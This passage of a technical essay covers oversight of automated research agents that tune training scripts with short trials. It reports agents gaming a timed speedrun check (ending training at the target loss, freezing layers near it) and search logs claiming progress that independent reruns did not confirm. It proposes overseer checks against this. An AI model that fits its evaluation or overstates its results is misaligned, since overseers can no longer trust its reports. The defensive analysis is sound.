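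Retesting five findings requires running the current script and five variants, each with one finding removed. With three seeds and two-hour runs, that takes 36 hours. A team that can't spare the time might retest only settings whose best values are known to depend on run length.

Two studies of agents that carry experience between tasks support the general idea. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, scored agents from 0 to 1 on 36 research and engineering tasks. Experience from other tasks raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average score by 0.093 but lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 0.017. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) found that retained experience helped five agents reach good solutions sooner on average, although poor follow-up or a bad final choice could cancel the benefit. It recommends explicitly testing assumptions carried over from earlier tasks. Neither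 study tested whether labels would have prevented the harm.

#### Removing accepted edits again

Re-ablation means removing accepted edits, usually one at a time, to see whether they still help. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* reports a full test on small networks that steer a simulated spacecraft. If removing an edit worsened the score by at least one standard deviation of the seed noise, the edit stayed. If the score changed by less than half a standard deviation over two seeds, the edit became a candidate for removal.

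On a rendezvous task, the agent had made nine edits. Five mattered individually, and removing any one of the other four made no measurable difference. But removing all four together made the result worse, so the system restored them. Without a final run of the simplified recipe, the researchers would have lost that improvement.

All these runs were the same length as the trials used to select the edits. To detect short-horizon bias, the removal test has to be run at the target length. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because nine edits have 36 pairs and 512 subsets.

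Another test takes less compute and compares versions of the script saved along the way. After 20 accepted edits, a team can train the original script and the versions after 5, 10, 15 and 20 edits for the target length. If the short-run score improved throughout but the long-run score stopped improving after the tenth edit, the next five edits are worth examining. This test also catches mistakes that removing one edit at a time would miss, like the smaller batch and new learning rate in the earlier example.

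#### Branches and reserved places

An abandoned version of the script can prove to be the better starting point once results from long runs arrive. Dalibard and Jaderberg's variant of population-based training benefited from keeping networks that greedy selection would have discarded. Safdar and Saadeldin propose that agents similarly keep a few champions in parallel, each following a different design idea, with trials shared between them.

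*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) seems to support the opposite conclusion. Its agents stayed increasingly close to their own past attempts, making fewer and smaller edits. Discarding all sessions and the candidate history from time to time, then restarting from the best candidate, improved results by up to 15% over parallel agents and up to 39% over a single agent.

The two ideas can be combined by keeping the branches on disk but hidden from the agents, so that a fresh agent can start from an old version without reading the arguments for abandoning it. Restarting only from the version with the best short-run score would pass the bias on to every new agent.

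Safdar and Saadeldin also suggest requiring the agent to try a new mechanism every so many experiments, even if it thinks the mechanism is unlikely to work. This only partly corrects short-horizon bias, because a five-minute trial will reject a mechanism whose benefit appears late, however many attempts the agent gets. The experiments reserved for new mechanisms therefore have to be long runs.

Such a reserve can have little effect on the expected result. In the promotion example, suppose eight of the ten long runs go to the short-run leaders and two go to candidates that make slower early progress for a known reason, such as a larger model or a longer warmup. Under the normal model, promoting eight leaders instead of ten lowers the winner's expected standing by about 0.05 standard deviations. The reserve is worthwhile if even one reserved candidate in a few rounds turns out to be a real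 late starter.

### Do long checks waste compute?

Long runs leave less compute for the search. In the promotion example, they use 1,200 of the 1,700 minutes, enough for 240 more short trials. An agent with good ideas may gain more from those trials than from the long runs.

Under the normal model, promotion, which mixes short and long runs, gives the selected candidate an expected long-run standing of about 2.3. If the agent used all 1,700 minutes for five-minute trials, it could test 340 candidates, but the top scorer would have an expected standing of about 1.6. Using all the time for long runs of 14 random candidates would give 1.7. Short trials alone become better than promotion only when the rank correlation exceeds about 0.85.

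So the objection holds where short trials are already reliable, which a test like the one above can show. It also holds if the model will be trained only for a short run. The calculation assumes that a long run takes two hours. When the target run takes months on thousands of processors, nobody can run ten candidates at full length, and even the longest practical check is a short trial.

In Wijaya's study, a graphics processor cost $0.44 an hour. At that price, the promotion scheme costs about $12, while giving all 100 candidates long runs costs $88. For experiments of this size, the waiting time matters more than the money, and the ten long runs can be done in parallel.

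Predicting which candidates are worth running can also reduce the number of runs. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, used language models to make this prediction for an agent's candidates. One version only read the plans, the code and earlier solutions, while another could also run small pilot experiments. Both reached the ordinary agent's 24-hour performance in about 15 hours, and the version with pilots had the higher final score, 0.729 against 0.711. The time saved could be used for long checks. But pilots are also short trials, so using them to choose candidates may still favor those that improve quickly at first.

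*AutoLLMResearch* (2026) trains agents on experiments that need little compute to choose configurations for ones that need much more. Its training environment draws on recorded experiments that used more than a million GPU-hours in total, at several levels of compute. Records like these let an agent learn how the results of short and long runs are related without repeating the long runs.

### Agents that learn to fit the long check

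If an agent sees the two-hour score of every promoted edit and keeps adjusting its script in response, two hours becomes the evaluation horizon. Edits that help for two hours but do harm after two days will then pass.

An agent can also fit details of the check that are unrelated to the quality of the training method. METR let six models work on the timed speedrun described earlier. One model's script ended training at the first check where the loss reached the target. Another's froze part of the network once the loss came within about 0.001 of the target. The competition's maintainer rejected both as brittle, though he thought freezing part of the network late in training was a reasonable idea.

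One protection is to withhold some results from the agents. In one version of the system in *Discovered, Not Designed* (2026), candidates from small-scale searches go through two intermediate tests and then full training. The agents see the intermediate results but not the scores or pass-or-fail outcomes of the full runs. The stated purpose is to keep a few early successes from pulling every search towards similar designs. Withholding this information also stops the agents from tuning their proposals to the full runs.

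If all long-run results are withheld from an agent, it never learns which edits failed in the long run and will go on proposing the same kind. Intermediate tests reduce this problem, and so does a one-bit answer. Bertran and colleagues told agents only whether each model beat the best so far, and the agents did as well as with full scores or better. With 5,000 validation examples, 50 queries and at most seven improvements, their theory guarantees with 95% confidence that the measured accuracy is within 2.4 percentage points of the true accuracy at the first improvement and within 4.7 at the seventh.

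Another test had a second agent rebuild the method from a prompt of a few dozen tokens, without the first agent's code or the validation data. Gains from exploiting the validation data disappeared in the rebuilt version. The test flagged every checkpoint that had exploited the data and wrongly flagged 9% of the rest.

Both methods protect against overfitting to the validation examples, but not to the run length. To address this, a team could draw the length of each check at random, say between 90 and 240 minutes, so that an edit tied to a particular step number gains no advantage. It could also keep one longer check hidden from all agents and use it only for the final choice. Each time the team resumes the search after a failure on that check, some information about it leaks, and the check becomes a little less independent.

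### What an overseer should ask to see

A log of accepted edits is a list of short-run gains. By construction every entry is an improvement, including the lucky ones and those that will do harm later, and the edits that would have paid off late are missing. A person responsible for such a loop should ask for:

- the length, model size, data and hardware of the trials, next to those of the run that the edits are for;
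- the rejected edits and their scores;
- the number of trials and seeds behind each claimed gain;
- long-run results for the original and the current script, on new seeds;
- every long check, including the failed ones, and a note of what the agent learned from it;
- loss curves and samples of the models' output.

The long-run comparison of two scripts matters most. It shows whether the accepted edits together have helped, and takes 720 minutes with three seeds per script and two-hour runs. It doesn't show which edits were responsible or whether the search missed something better. To check for missed improvements, the overseer can pick a few rejected edits at random and train with each for the target length.

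Someone other than the agent should launch these runs. METR did more than 40 new runs of each solution for which an agent had claimed progress. They showed less progress than the search logs had, and none for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had real speedups of about 1.5% and 1%, respectively. The maintainer judged that roughly 60% and 50% of those speedups came from changes worth adopting, and described much of the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs" that would be less useful for other models.

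Hu and Tang measured how much a small independent check helps. In loops that selected versions by their scores on 16 questions, the final score exceeded accuracy on new questions by 13 to 20 points. Testing the first and last versions on 64 questions that the loop had never used took a tenth as many evaluations as the search. This check removed the average overstatement and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still as large as many real gains, so an overseer needs a few hundred questions to confirm a small improvement. Similarly, in training runs, three seeds will reveal only large reversals.

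Scores alone may not explain a reversal. In *Athanor* (2026), a system in which agents research how to tune language models after pretraining, one improvement came from reading the models' answers. Many of the answers that hit the length limit were stuck repeating themselves, which the scores could not have shown. Li and colleagues likewise found that GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had similar final results for different reasons. GPT-5.5 more often produced working changes, while Gemini was better at keeping its gains and recovering from setbacks. To collect this evidence, they only had to ask the agents to save every version and keep a journal.

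The overseer should also know who controls the trial length. Akhbari treats the evaluator as part of the research system, and trial length is one of the evaluator's settings. If an agent can shorten its trials to run more of them, it can make the bias worse without changing the training method. Changing the trial length therefore needs the same approval as changing the test data.
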